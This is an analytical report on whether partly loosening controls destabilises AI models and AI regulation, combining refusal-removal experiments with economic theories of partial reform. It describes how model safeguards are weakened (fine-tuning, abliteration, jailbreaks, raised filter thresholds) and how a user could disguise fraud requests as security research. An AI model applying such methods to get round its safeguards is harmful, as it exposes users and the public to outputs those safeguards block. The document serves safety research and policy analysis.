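# Does partly loosening controls make AI systems and the institutions that govern them unstable?

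## What the claim says and what would count as instability

Partial relaxation means weakening or removing some of the restrictions on a system while others stay in force. A company does this when it lets its chatbot discuss a topic the chatbot used to decline, and a parliament does it when it postpones half of a law. Opponents often argue that the loosening will spread to things nobody meant to loosen, go further than planned, or make the whole arrangement collapse. The idea is old (Tocqueville wrote that a bad government is in most danger when it begins to reform), and it now comes up in two debates about artificial intelligence. One is about how language models behave after someone weakens their guardrails, meaning any restrictions on what they output. The other is about AI regulation that governments postpone or lift in stages.

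The argument has a strong form and a weak form, which are easy to confuse. The strong form is that partly relaxing controls is worse than either keeping them or removing them altogether. The weak form is only that partly relaxing controls carries risks outside the area where they are relaxed.

The strong and weak forms of the claim need different comparisons. Let r be the share of the control that has been removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and let H(r) be the resulting harm. The strong form is true if, for some r between 0 and 1, H(r) is greater than both H(0) and H(1). Testing it requires comparing three cases: the intact system, the partly loosened one and the fully stripped one. The weak form is true if harm outside the loosened area is greater at r than at 0. Testing it requires only the first two cases, provided that harm outside the area is measured.

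Evidence for the weak form can count against the strong one. If every loosening raises harm everywhere and full removal raises it most, the weak form is true but the strong form is false, because harm never falls as more controls are removed. In practice, the weak form is a reason to be careful about what else might change when a control is loosened. The strong form is a reason never to start loosening, but it is equally a reason for anyone who has already started to remove every control, which the people who use this argument seldom want.

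### How developers restrict a model, and how governments loosen a law

After its initial training, a language model will continue almost any text, including harmful text, so developers add safeguards in layers. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, calls this defence-in-depth. Some safeguards are added during training, some when a company builds the model into a product, and some after release, so that if one fails, another may still work.

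Refusal training, the innermost layer, teaches a model to decline requests its developer considers harmful. Typically, people rate the model's answers, and training then adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine what it outputs) to make well-rated answers more likely. Anyone who can alter the weights can loosen this layer by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. After enough examples of hacking questions with helpful answers, the model will decline fewer hacking questions. A cruder method, abliteration, edits the weights directly so that the model largely stops refusing. The original developer cannot prevent either method on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input that gets the model to comply despite its training, without changing the weights.

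A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an operator, such as a shop with a customer-service bot, gives the model before the user writes anything. The operator can loosen it by editing the text, but how much the edit can change depends on the developer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which operators and users cannot override, from defaults, which they can. For example, the model should generally roast a user who asks for it, despite a default policy against abuse, but it should refuse to help with a bomb whatever the instructions.

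The outermost layer is a filter, a separate program that checks the user's text or the model's answer and blocks what scores too high for harm. Operators loosen it by raising the blocking threshold or switching it off. Partial loosening is an ordinary product feature. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists four main categories that app developers can adjust (harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content), but nobody can disable the protections against severe harms such as child exploitation. A companion page, *Safety settings*, gives the example of a video game whose makers might accept more "dangerous" dialogue. Microsoft lets all customers change the severity thresholds of its filters but requires approval to turn the filters partly or fully off.

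A loosening is much more likely to spread at some of these layers than at others. A threshold for harassment is one number, and changing it doesn't change the threshold for hate speech. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every answer, so side effects are much less surprising.

Governments can loosen a law in four main ways. Repeal removes a duty, and postponement keeps the duty but moves its date. An exemption releases certain firms or uses from the duty. Under non-enforcement, the text stays the same but the regulator stops inspecting or fining. Some of these are easier to reverse than others, since a regulator can resume enforcement without a vote, while restoring a repealed duty takes new legislation. Legal systems have no equivalent of a model's shared weights, so if loosening one rule weakens another, it does so through people's expectations. For example, a firm that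 has seen one deadline postponed may stop preparing for the next. A finding about models is therefore evidence about laws only if someone can show that the two work alike.

### Four outcomes, and a change that is none of them

"Instability" is too vague to test, but four more precise terms can replace it. Spillover is a change in behaviour outside the area where controls are loosened. Overshoot is a change inside that area that goes further than intended. A threshold jump is a large change in behaviour from a small further loosening. Reversal is reimposing a control after loosening it, sometimes repeatedly.

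A shift to a different but steady behaviour is not instability in any of these senses, since people loosen a restriction because they want something to change. Suppose a model refuses 95% of hacking requests and its developer wants it to refuse 50%. If it then refuses 50% month after month, the relaxation has worked as intended. A critic who thinks 50% is far too low is objecting to the developer's goal.

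Each outcome requires different evidence. Showing overshoot requires a target stated beforehand, which many relaxations lack. Showing a threshold jump requires measurements at several degrees of loosening, because a single before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish a sudden jump from a steep but gradual change. Spillover can be stable. A model that settles at a lower refusal rate on every subject is not unstable in the engineering sense, even though nobody asked for so broad a change. Reversal is the hardest to interpret because people decide to reverse for different reasons. A company may restore a rule because loosening it did harm, because it got bad press, or because it was watching closely and could easily correct a problem, and a government's rule may return because that government lost an election.

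### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in each of the ten categories used in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026): weapons, drugs, hacking, self-harm, hate speech, fraud, privacy, illegal activities, manipulation and violence. The developer wants to serve security researchers, so it fine-tunes the model to refuse only half of the hacking requests. The figures below are invented and show the percentage of requests refused.

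| Category | Before | No spillover | Mild spillover | Threshold jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (loosened) | 95 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Fraud | 95 | 95 | 85 | 40 |
| Privacy | 95 | 95 | 85 | 40 |
| Each of the other seven | 95 | 95 | 93 | 40 |
| Average of all ten | 95 | 90.5 | 87.1 | 37 |

In the last column's hypothetical case, the developer had already reached the "no spillover" result and then trained a little more, hoping to bring hacking down from 50% to 45%. Instead, hacking fell to 10% and everything else to 40%. That outcome also includes overshoot and spillover, but it counts as a jump because the last step was small. After a drastic loosening, the same figures would count only as severe spillover.

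The average refusal rate is a poor guide to whether the developer overshot or the loosening spilled over into other categories. If the developer had overshot, with the refusal rate for hacking at 20% and the other nine categories unchanged, the average would be 87.5%, almost the same as under mild spillover. Spillover also looks smaller than it is when refusal rates are near 100%. With 100 requests per category, the original model answers 45 harmful requests outside hacking, while under mild spillover it answers 79, or three-quarters more. But the drop from 95% to 93% in any one category is no bigger than the sampling error on 100 requests, which is about two points.

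Refusal rates cannot settle the strong form. A fully stripped model refuses almost nothing, so no partly loosened model can do worse on that measure. Anyone defending the strong form for AI models has to name another harm that a partly loosened model causes more of than a fully stripped one. Misplaced trust is a candidate, because users may rely on guardrails that no longer work, whereas they would have been wary of a model that plainly had none.

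A real experiment produced similar figures. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight model, Mistral-7B, to stop refusing cybersecurity requests and then measured refusals in seven domains. Cybersecurity refusals fell from 67% to 6%. Refusals in a separate domain that the paper labels "safety" fell from 94% to 64%, while toxicity went only from 100% to 99% and privacy stayed at 28%. The paper calls the unwanted drop emergent misalignment, a term that more often means broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example. This report calls it spillover, and it affected the safety domain much more than the others.

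### What a fair test needs

A test needs a baseline, and real baselines vary between domains. Before any loosening, the model that Mushtaq and colleagues used refused every toxicity prompt but only 23% of prompts on "sensitive content". A refusal rate that starts at 23% can't fall much further, so if it stays flat, that is weak evidence that the effects didn't spread.

Unmodified models also vary in which harmful requests they refuse. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four such models, 20 times each, varying only the random seed and the temperature (a setting for how much chance enters the choice of words). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts were refused on some runs and partly or fully answered on others. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% had inconsistent results, partly because of the AI judge that graded the answers. Nearly nine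 in ten copyright requests had inconsistent results, while none of the self-harm requests did. Much of this variation cancels out in an average over hundreds of prompts, but it may not in a category of twenty. A researcher who runs each prompt only once before and once after a change to a model's controls could therefore find "spillover" even if the change had no effect.

Researchers most easily neglect the requirement for a matched control, which is a system changed to the same extent without loosening anything. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 versions. Compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 points after training on two collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and by 15 after training on a similar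 collection about programming. Training on maths word problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals unchanged, although the maths problems raised harmful compliance in one model by 23 to 35 points. None of this training was intended to loosen refusals. So if a researcher trains a model to answer hacking questions and fraud refusals fall by 15 points, they cannot attribute the fall to the loosening unless they show that the same amount of training on harmless questions, in the same style, does not produce a similar fall.

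One control run is not enough either. Cao and colleagues found that runs identical except for the random seed differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) contains a similar case, in which a small Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness after the same training, depending on the seed.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) tries to compare training on answers with training on refusals, but lists the comparison as unresolved. A model that refuses everything passes every safety measure in the paper, so a good score from the refusal-trained models proved nothing. The training sets also differed in variety, with 1,000 distinct answers but only 1 or 154 distinct refusals, which might have caused any difference in outcome.

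Another useful control is to tighten a restriction and see whether the effect spreads. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained a model to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its refusals of such requests rose from 9% to 85%, but its wrongful refusals on a set of safe prompts that merely sound dangerous also rose, from 2% to 74%. At least some spillover therefore comes from training being imprecise, whether it tightens or loosens a restriction. Spillover of that kind does little to support the claim that loosening as such is unstable.

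The same experiment shows why the measure outside the target area has to include harmless requests. Unsafe responses fell from 26% to 0.14% on three general benchmarks of harmful requests, but that drop is misleading without the result for harmless ones. For a law, the equivalent would be data on how well firms comply with the neighbouring duties that stayed in force, and on what those duties cost them. Regulators often collect neither kind of data.

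Finally, a fair test has to count the relaxations that caused no trouble. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) removed the explicit statement of refusal from the example responses in safety training. The resulting models refused fewer harmless requests, and safety stayed comparable on four jailbreak-style benchmarks. López-Ávila and colleagues tried a similar repair, adding pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic. Wrongful refusals on unseen pairs fell from 33% to 4%, but rightful refusals also fell slightly, from 92% to 88%.

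Results like these are published because someone set out to measure them. Nobody writes a paper or news story when a games company raises a filter threshold and nothing happens, or when a ministry grants a minor exemption that everyone forgets. Twenty well-documented failures could therefore come from twenty-five relaxations or from several thousand, and we couldn't tell which from the list of failures alone. The problem is worse for laws than for models, because a laboratory can fine-tune the same model again with a new seed, but a country postpones a given statute only once. The closest match for comparison is usually another country that differs in many other ways.

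## Theoretical arguments about half-finished reform

Much of the case against partly loosening controls rests on theory, most of which historians and economists developed to explain why monarchies and planned economies collapsed while their rulers were trying to improve them. The arguments describe different mechanisms, so someone can accept one and reject the rest, although people tend to merge them in debate into the single claim that half-measures are dangerous.

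### Tocqueville on raised expectations

In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), Alexis de Tocqueville tried to explain why the French overthrew the monarchy under Louis XVI and not in harder times. By his account, France had been growing richer and its government milder. He argued that people put up with a burden as long as they think it inevitable. Once a government lifts some burdens, the others start to look like choices that could be reversed, and people resent them more than they resented the heavier burden they had before.

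Tocqueville supported this by comparing places. The region around Paris, where the old order had decayed furthest, became a centre of the revolution, while parts of western France where more of it survived took up arms against the revolution. French peasants, many of whom already owned land, hated their few remaining feudal dues more than German peasants hated serfdom, which still existed in much of Germany. He also blamed the way the crown explained its reforms. In 1776 it abolished the corvée, unpaid forced labour on the roads, with an edict that described how unjustly the system treated the poor. It restored the corvée within months, so people could now use the king's own words against his policy.

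Tocqueville's mechanism requires that people notice the change, infer that more is possible, and raise their hopes faster than the government can deliver. They must also be able to act on their anger, and loosening controls may make that easier. He predicts what this report calls spillover, because resentment grows over burdens the reform left in place. He says much less about what would have happened if the crown had removed every burden at once, so his argument supports the weak form of the claim and only half of the strong one.

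The evidence for Tocqueville's argument is thinner than its fame suggests. The crown was reforming partly because it was running out of money, and a bankrupt government may fall whether or not it reforms. Paris differed from the rural west in many ways besides the state of its feudal dues. Tocqueville also gave no way to predict which reforms would end in revolution. Holmes, lecturing in the early 1990s on the collapse of communism, warned against settling for Tocqueville's well-turned phrases about reform and looked for concepts in his work that could explain something.

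### Second best

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's theory of second best, from 1956, needs no resentment at all. Suppose a planner wants to maximise welfare F(x₁, …, xₙ), where the x's are quantities of goods, subject to a limit on resources, G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0. At the best point, the rate at which people would swap any good i for good n equals the rate at which producers can convert one into the other:

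Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ, where the subscripts mark partial derivatives.

Suppose that something permanently breaks this equality for good 1, so that F₁/Fₙ = k·G₁/Gₙ, with k different from 1. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that the planner then generally does better by departing from the equality for the other goods too. The conditions for the best attainable point acquire extra terms, which depend on how the other goods interact with good 1 and can be positive or negative. When one distortion has to stay, removing another may therefore help or hurt.

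In an invented example, a state licence gives one factory the sole right to sell a product. Each unit costs 20 to make and does 50 of pollution damage, which the factory doesn't pay for. If Q units are on sale, the price is 100 − Q. This market has two faults. The monopoly pushes sales too low, because the factory can raise the price by selling less, and the unpaid pollution damage pushes them too high. The table shows the value to buyers minus production costs and pollution damage.

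| | Pollution is free | Producers pay 50 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed monopoly | 400 | 337.5 |
| Open competition | −800 | 450 |

Abolishing the licence without charging for pollution turns a gain of 400 into a loss of 800, because output doubles from 40 units to 80. Doing both gives the best result, a gain of 450. This is the pattern the strong form describes.

In the same table, tightening controls by charging for pollution also makes things worse on its own, because the monopoly was already producing only slightly too much. This makes it hard to use the theory against loosening in particular. The result also depends on the numbers. If each unit caused 10 of damage instead of 50, abolishing the licence alone would raise the total from 2,000 to 2,400, close to the best possible 2,450.

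Economists have disagreed ever since about what the theorem implies for policy. According to *Second‐Best Theory* (2017), a survey of the field, early studies asked whether governments should still correct the sectors they control when distortions persist elsewhere. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, rejected an argument that piecemeal correction is the best policy under quite general conditions, and restated the original result as showing that a change's effect depends on its context. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* is harsher, dismissing the theorem as a blackboard exercise that cannot advance real policy questions. That goes too far, because the theorem does show that a step towards an ideal isn't necessarily an improvement. But it doesn't justify assuming that the step is harmful, so a critic who uses it to oppose a reform has to name the fault that the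 removed control was offsetting.

### Freed buyers and a fixed price

The Soviet collapse prompted a more specific theory. *The Transition to a Market Economy* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) models a planned economy in which producers may sell to private firms at any price but can charge state firms only the official price. In this model, subsidised inputs can flow to private firms even when state firms value them more, and total output can fall.

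Suppose, again with invented figures, that a refinery has ten truckloads of fuel. A state bus factory can turn each load into output worth 300 roubles. A private cooperative can make 400 roubles from each of its first two loads, but only 150 from each additional load. The official price is 100 roubles a load.

Under the old plan, an official orders the refinery to deliver all ten loads to the factory. Then the government lets the refinery choose its customers. The cooperative offers 110 a load. The factory would pay 250 but is not allowed to pay more than 100, so the refinery sells all ten loads to the cooperative. The cooperative uses eight of them for work worth half as much as the factory's would have been.

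| Arrangement | Loads to factory | Loads to cooperative | Value produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan enforced, no market | 10 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Refinery free to choose, factory's price fixed | 0 | 10 | 2,000 |
| All prices free | 8 | 2 | 3,200 |

Partial reform is again the worst of the three. It does damage because the seller is free to choose a buyer while one of the buyers is not allowed to bid, and the damage depends on how low the official price is. At an official price of 200, the cooperative would buy only its two good loads, because a third would cost more than it was worth. The factory would get the other eight, and partial reform would produce the full 3,200.

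Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *Reversing the Soviet Economic Collapse*, applied this reasoning to events as they happened. They cited a complaint by the head of an oil distribution concern that refineries were selling to cooperatives, which resold the oil at three times the state price while official users ran short. Losses spread down the supply chain because Soviet firms typically had one supplier for each input. If a builder didn't get cement, the other materials rusted or rotted on the site. Shortages also arose without a rival buyer. Because money was losing its value and firms now had more freedom, they hoarded inputs as savings, and firms downstream stopped work for lack of them.

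Murphy and his co-authors' conclusion comes close to the strong form. They argued that either a tightly enforced plan or an effective market can coordinate an economy, and that adding some market trade to a mostly planned system can reduce output. They also argued that loosening controls in one place puts pressure on its neighbours. If Ukraine freed its prices and Belorussia did not, Belorussian farms would sell their crops in Ukraine, and shortages at home would push the Belorussian government either to free prices too or to close the border. They saw the Soviet authorities' stricter policing of deliveries and bans on trading cooperatives, both reversals in the sense used here, as consequences of partial reform.

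The model predicts collapse only if the free and controlled parts of the system draw on the same resource, the fixed price is well below what the freed buyers will pay, and nobody enforces the old deliveries. *The Lessons of China's Transition to a Market Economy*, by Lin, Cai and Li, lists the 1992 paper as an example of the view that piecemeal reform defeats itself, and cites China's fast growth as evidence against that view. This is a little unfair, since Murphy and colleagues offered their model to explain why partial reform worked in China as well as why it failed in Russia.

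### Winners who want to stop halfway

In the fuel example, the cooperative gains most from the half-finished reform. It pays 1,100 roubles for fuel that it uses to earn 2,000, a gain of 900. Under the plan it gained nothing. If all prices were free, the factory's demand would push the price up to about 300, and the cooperative would make only 200 on its two good loads. It therefore has reason to resist a return to the plan and almost as much reason to resist freeing all prices.

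Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, built a theory of post-communist politics on this incentive. He argued that the early winners from reform were a bigger obstacle to it than the early losers. Most economists had expected the losers to vote the reformers out, because living standards would follow a J-curve, falling before they rose. Among the winners, managers who had acquired their own firms stripped the assets, bankers who profited from distorted financial markets opposed stabilising the currency, and local officials kept competitors out of their regions. They wanted to stop the reform where it was rather than restore communism.

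Hellman models reform as a series of separate decisions on prices, banks, privatisation and so on, where others had pictured a single vote on a whole programme. The winners' income rises at first, because they can trade between the reformed and unreformed parts of the economy, and falls later as further reforms close the gaps. They support each step until their income peaks and try to veto later ones. They tend to succeed because they are few and each has a lot at stake, while the cost is spread across everybody else. Hellman therefore expected partial reform to last longest where the losers had little political voice, and he recommended including them in decisions. The J-curve had led others to recommend shielding governments from them.

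The veto is essential because the refinery in the fuel example would earn 3,000 roubles with all prices free, compared with 1,100 under partial reform. It would therefore lobby for more freedom, while the cooperative would lobby for less. Reform would stall only if the cooperative had more influence or the refinery's manager secretly owned the cooperative.

Hellman's theory predicts a bad arrangement that lasts, though it is often cited as a warning that partial reform is unstable. In a footnote to *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, Roland (2001) pointed out a conflict between two claims made by some advocates of rapid reform. They argued that reforms depend so heavily on one another that an economy cannot rest halfway and must go forward or back, but they also warned that partial reform would create interests strong enough to freeze the process. Roland observed that if halfway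 is inherently unstable, the process cannot freeze there. The two claims can be reconciled only if halfway is bad for the country but good for whoever decides, and then "unstable" is the wrong word for it. Hellman predicts high harm at a partial r, with no threshold jump and no reversal.

### The case for reforming in stages

China freed many of its markets without first dismantling central planning. Lau, Qian and Roland (1997), in *Reform Without Losers*, modelled this dual-track approach as a way to make an economy efficient while leaving nobody worse off. Firms keep their obligations and entitlements under the old plan, at the old prices, and may trade freely beyond them.

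In the refinery example, the government would still make the refinery deliver ten loads to the factory at 100 roubles each, but the factory could now resell them. Suppose it sells two loads to the cooperative at, say, 350 each. The cooperative uses them to produce output worth 800 and gains 100. The factory gives up output worth 600 and receives 700, so it also gains 100. The refinery gets its usual 1,000. Total output is 3,200, as high as it would be if all prices were free.

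If the government simply freed every price, the factory would have to pay about 300 a load and would lose the 2,000 roubles of profit it made under the plan, so its managers and workers would fight the reform. The right to buy ten loads at 100 compensates the factory without distorting its decisions, because the size of the benefit doesn't depend on what the factory does next. Economists call this a lump-sum transfer.

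Lau and colleagues stressed that the dual-track scheme requires the state to keep enforcing the plan and to free the market track completely. In a companion paper, *Pareto-Improving Economic Reforms through Dual-Track Liberalization*, Lau, Qian and Roland added that the original plan must have been feasible, because nobody can enforce deliveries that never existed. Compared with the Soviet case, the dual track implies that partial reform did damage by releasing sellers from old duties before buyers could compete, and that opening a market at the margin was harmless in itself.

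In *Chinese Transition Paths*, Bramall objected that calling this reform without losers ignores the people who bought goods in the state sector at low prices and resold them at much higher prices. He traced much of China's inequality to the fortunes they made. This doesn't quite contradict the model, which compares each person's position with their position under the plan and doesn't measure equality. But it matters for the politics, because people who grow rich on the gap between two prices are the early winners Hellman feared.

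A separate defence of gradual reform concerns learning. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, considered a government that doesn't know how its reforms will turn out and can choose their speed and order. Suppose a package of two reforms either succeeds, which is worth 100, or fails. Introducing both at once and then undoing them after a failure costs 60. The government can instead introduce one, learn from it whether the package will work, and then continue or retreat. The half-reformed period costs 10, and retreating from it costs another 10. (These numbers are invented too.) If p is the probability of success, the expected values are:

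- both at once: 100p − 60(1 − p) = 160p − 60
- in stages: 90p − 20(1 − p) = 110p − 20

Voters who want a positive expected value would accept the staged version at any p above about 18%, but the sudden version only above 37.5%. Staged reform is better until p reaches 80%, after which the loss from delay exceeds the value of being able to retreat. Dewatripont and Roland's formal model is much richer, but it also implies that gradual packages can be easier to start.

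In this example, stopping halfway is worse than never starting and, if the reform is a good one, worse than finishing. Starting is still the right choice over a wide range of odds that the reform is good. The bad midpoint even helps keep reform going, because people who have seen good results from the first reform must accept the next one or lose what they gained. Roland therefore advised starting with reforms likely to please voters, since a painful first step builds support for going back. So even where the strong form holds, it is a reason to avoid stopping halfway, but not always a reason to leave a control alone.

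Staging can also be preferable when full reform is too expensive. In *The Virtues of Gradualism and Legitimacy in the Transition to a Market Economy*, Dewatripont and Roland (1991) studied a government that must pay workers to leave inefficient jobs without knowing what other work each could find. If those payments strain the budget enough, partial reform is better than full reform. They also found that a government that controls the order of votes can win majorities for a plan that harms most voters over time, by threatening voters that it will build the next majority without them. Gradualism therefore does not guarantee consent, and its other advantages disappear if people learn nothing about the second stage from the first or if nobody can undo the first.

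### Hirschman on arguments that opponents always use

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman surveyed two centuries of opposition to change. He found the same three arguments used against the rights declared in the French Revolution, the extension of the vote and the welfare state. The perversity thesis is that a reform will produce the opposite of what its supporters want. The futility thesis is that it will change nothing important. The jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger an earlier, more valuable achievement. The warning that partly loosening controls will backfire is a perversity argument, and the warning that it will bring down the remaining safeguards is a jeopardy argument.

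Hirschman thought people use these arguments partly because they are attractive. The claim that a reform will backfire is simple and surprising, and it lets a speaker oppose the reform without opposing its aim. He also noticed that the perversity and futility arguments are hard to reconcile. The first assumes that society is so volatile that even a small reform can have the opposite of its intended effect, while the second assumes that society hardly changes however much anyone tries to reform it.

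When opponents of reform often predict disaster wrongly, their warnings lose most of their value as evidence. Suppose one reform in ten backfires. If opponents predict disaster every time, a listener learns nothing from the prediction, and the chance that a reform will backfire is still 10%. If they predict it for 90% of the reforms that backfire and 60% of those that don't, a warning raises the chance to only about 14%. False alarms don't weaken separate evidence of danger, such as an official price far below the market price and an inspectorate that has stopped inspecting.

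Hirschman accepted that some reforms backfire, but he did not count how often such predictions came true. He selected the arguments in his book because they were alike, so the book cannot provide the one-in-ten figure or any other rate. Near the end he criticized reformers, his own side, for equally mechanical habits, including the belief that all good reforms support one another and the warning that failure to act will bring catastrophe. Anyone in a dispute about AI can use the stock arguments. The claim that relaxing one safety rule will endanger the others is a jeopardy argument, and the claim that a strict rule will drive development to less careful companies is a perversity argument, but neither is wrong just because it fits a familiar pattern.

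### What each mechanism needs

The arguments differ most in the conditions they require. Several apply only where there are people with hopes or interests, so they don't apply to a model's weights.

| Mechanism | What it needs | With a regulator or company | In a model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised expectations | People who notice a change, hope for more and can act | Could apply to firms, voters and users | No counterpart |
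| Second best | Two faults that partly cancel | Could apply | Possible in principle |
| Diversion | Trade between free and controlled parts, a fixed price or rule that binds only one side, weak enforcement | Could apply where firms can move work into an exempt category | No counterpart |
| Entrenched winners | A group that profits from the gap and can block further change | Could apply | No counterpart |
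| Dual track | Old duties still enforced, full freedom beyond them | Could apply where the duties are specific | No counterpart |
| Learning in stages | Informative early results and a cheap retreat | Could apply | Applies to the developer's decisions, not to the weights |

Users can bring some of these mechanisms back. If a developer lets its model answer hacking questions for security researchers, a fraudster may present a question about stealing card details as security research. This resembles diversion, with requests moving from the controlled category to the free one, and it depends on how well the model tells the two apart. Users who see a company drop one refusal may also press it to drop others, as Tocqueville would expect. Neither effect requires the model to treat an identical request about fraud differently, so a test that sends the same prompts before and after the loosening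 would miss both.

A company that serves a model from its own computers can reverse a change unusually easily, because it can keep a copy of the old weights and switch back within hours. Once it has published the weights, it can't recall them, and the argument for learning in stages then depends on what the company tested before release.

The theory of second best is the only argument here that might apply to a model's weights. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the theorem's mathematics from its economic interpretation and extends it to other subjects, including abstract moral principles. Training also involves a compromise between several aims, so it could leave two faults that offset each other. For example, a model might be too ready to believe users who claim to be doctors, but also too reluctant to discuss drug doses with anyone. If fine-tuning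 removed only the reluctance, the model might give dangerous doses to anyone who claimed to have a medical degree. The theorem allows for such cases but does not predict how common they are, or whether a given loosening would do harm or good. Finding out requires loosening a model and measuring what else changes.

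## Experiments that weaken a model's refusals

Several research groups have deliberately loosened a model's controls and measured what else changed. Typically, they reduce an open-weight model's refusals, then put the same questions to the original and altered versions. These experiments provide the most direct evidence about models because the researchers control the loosening themselves. They mostly use models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which cost less to retrain. Because the experiments change the model's weights, their results apply better to fine-tuned and abliterated models than to a commercial chatbot whose operator has edited its system prompt.

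### Loosening one subject at a time

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) weakened the refusals of two open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B. They used "refusal unlearning", which trains a model to make its own earlier refusals less likely without showing it any harmful answers. They applied it to each model separately for cybersecurity and for safety, which made four cases. In one of these, Mistral lost most of its cybersecurity refusals and, along with them, about a third of its "safety" refusals.

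Loosening refusals on cybersecurity had little effect on refusals in other domains. Qwen's refusals on cybersecurity fell from 93% to 10%, but its average refusal rate across the other six domains fell only from 68% to 64%. Mistral's average fell from 65% to 58%, mostly because it refused fewer requests in the safety domain. Loosening refusals on safety had much wider effects. The table shows the percentage of requests refused before the loosening, after it, and after a second version of the training that included examples of refusals to keep.

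| Domain | Mistral before | After | After, with kept refusals | Qwen before | After | After, with kept refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (loosened) | 94 | 37 | 41 | 98 | 18 | 16 |
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 10 | 70 | 93 | 13 | 55 |
| Bias | 97 | 40 | 57 | 100 | 62 | 70 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 97 | 94 | 100 | 71 | 83 |
| Medical and legal | 46 | 17 | 26 | 42 | 33 | 38 |
| Privacy | 28 | 10 | 18 | 32 | 25 | 25 |
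| Sensitive content | 23 | 17 | 33 | 35 | 7 | 12 |

In both models, cybersecurity refusals fell by about as many points as safety refusals (57 in Mistral and 80 in Qwen), although these runs targeted only safety. Much of this is probably because the safety category is so broad. Its prompts came from four general collections of harmful requests, so unlearning those refusals comes close to loosening refusals in general. Mistral's internal representation of safety also overlapped with those of all the other domains before retraining, whereas cybersecurity overlapped mainly with safety. The comparison is less clean in Qwen because the researchers' usual light form of training didn't work for safety there, so they retrained all of the model's weights.

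The biggest drops are too large to be chance differences between runs. Mistral's bias refusals fell by 57 points, more than twice the widest gap that Cao and colleagues found between runs differing only in their random seed. The models also kept most of their general knowledge after the training. Their scores on a test of it fell by about one point in Mistral and hardly at all in Qwen, partly because the researchers stopped training early to protect those scores. But the experiment had no matched control, so some of the spillover may come from retraining itself. Some of the spillover was also welcome, since the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that Qwen wrongly refused fell from 52% to 11%.

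Keeping some refusals in the training data restored some of the lost refusals. Mistral's cybersecurity refusals recovered completely, but its bias refusals rose only from 40% to 57%. Averaged over the six domains outside safety, the kept examples recovered about three-fifths of the loss in Mistral and less than two-fifths in Qwen. They worked much better when Mushtaq and colleagues loosened the models by ordinary fine-tuning on compliant answers. The six-domain average then recovered to 58% in Qwen, compared with 67% originally, and to 69% in Mistral, compared with 60% originally. Safety refusals stayed low throughout, so the intended loosening remained in place.

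Most of the spillover from fine-tuning was therefore avoidable. But the kept examples came from the same domains that the researchers later tested, and a domain that nobody thought to include would not have been protected. The sets of kept examples were small, but they were one to three times as large as the set of refusals to unlearn, and the published figures come from whichever of the three sizes gave the best results.

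### Side effects where there is nothing to refuse

Counting refusals can reveal side effects only on other refusals. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026), an independent researcher, looked for side effects in a task that no model would decline. He had models play the research director of an investment fund. Each model read the same analysts' briefs and the same transcript of a debate, then predicted whether a share would rise or fall over the next few weeks. He used 18 weeks of data on 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. He tested the original and abliterated versions of two models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and asked each version for each prediction five times, which gave 21,600 predictions in total. The original models never refused, so abliteration had no refusals to remove, and any difference it made is a side effect.

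The abliterated models were more optimistic than the originals. Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0), and Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). The market's rise over the period cannot explain these gaps, because both versions of each model read identical briefs, and the gaps also appeared in weeks when the market fell (9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen).

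After abliteration, Qwen's average stated confidence rose by 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Gemma's fell by only 0.008. However, the share of Gemma's predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or less grew from 16% to 30%. Fafuła argues that if abliteration simply made models less inhibited, both should have become more confident. The abliterated Qwen also used a one-week horizon less often, for about 55% of its predictions compared with about 95% for the original.

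These changes did not make the models erratic. In all four versions, the five answers to the same question agreed with one another between 91% and 95% of the time. Abliteration made the models more bullish, but they remained as consistent as before. The shift was a side effect, since the purpose of abliteration is to remove refusals. It could still matter to someone who uses an "uncensored" model as an agent and assumes that it will make the same decisions as the original.

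The evidence is narrow despite the number of predictions, because it comes from one author, one task in Polish, one assigned role, and models abliterated by a single publisher. Of the three hypotheses that Fafuła registered in advance, only the one about optimism held up. The second concerned very low confidence, which almost never occurred in any version. The third concerned words expressing doubt. Both abliterated models used fewer of these words, but Fafuła treats this result as exploratory because he compiled the word list after the run. He also didn't test a version with an equally large edit in a random direction, which would have shown whether removing refusals causes the optimism or whether any edit of that size could.

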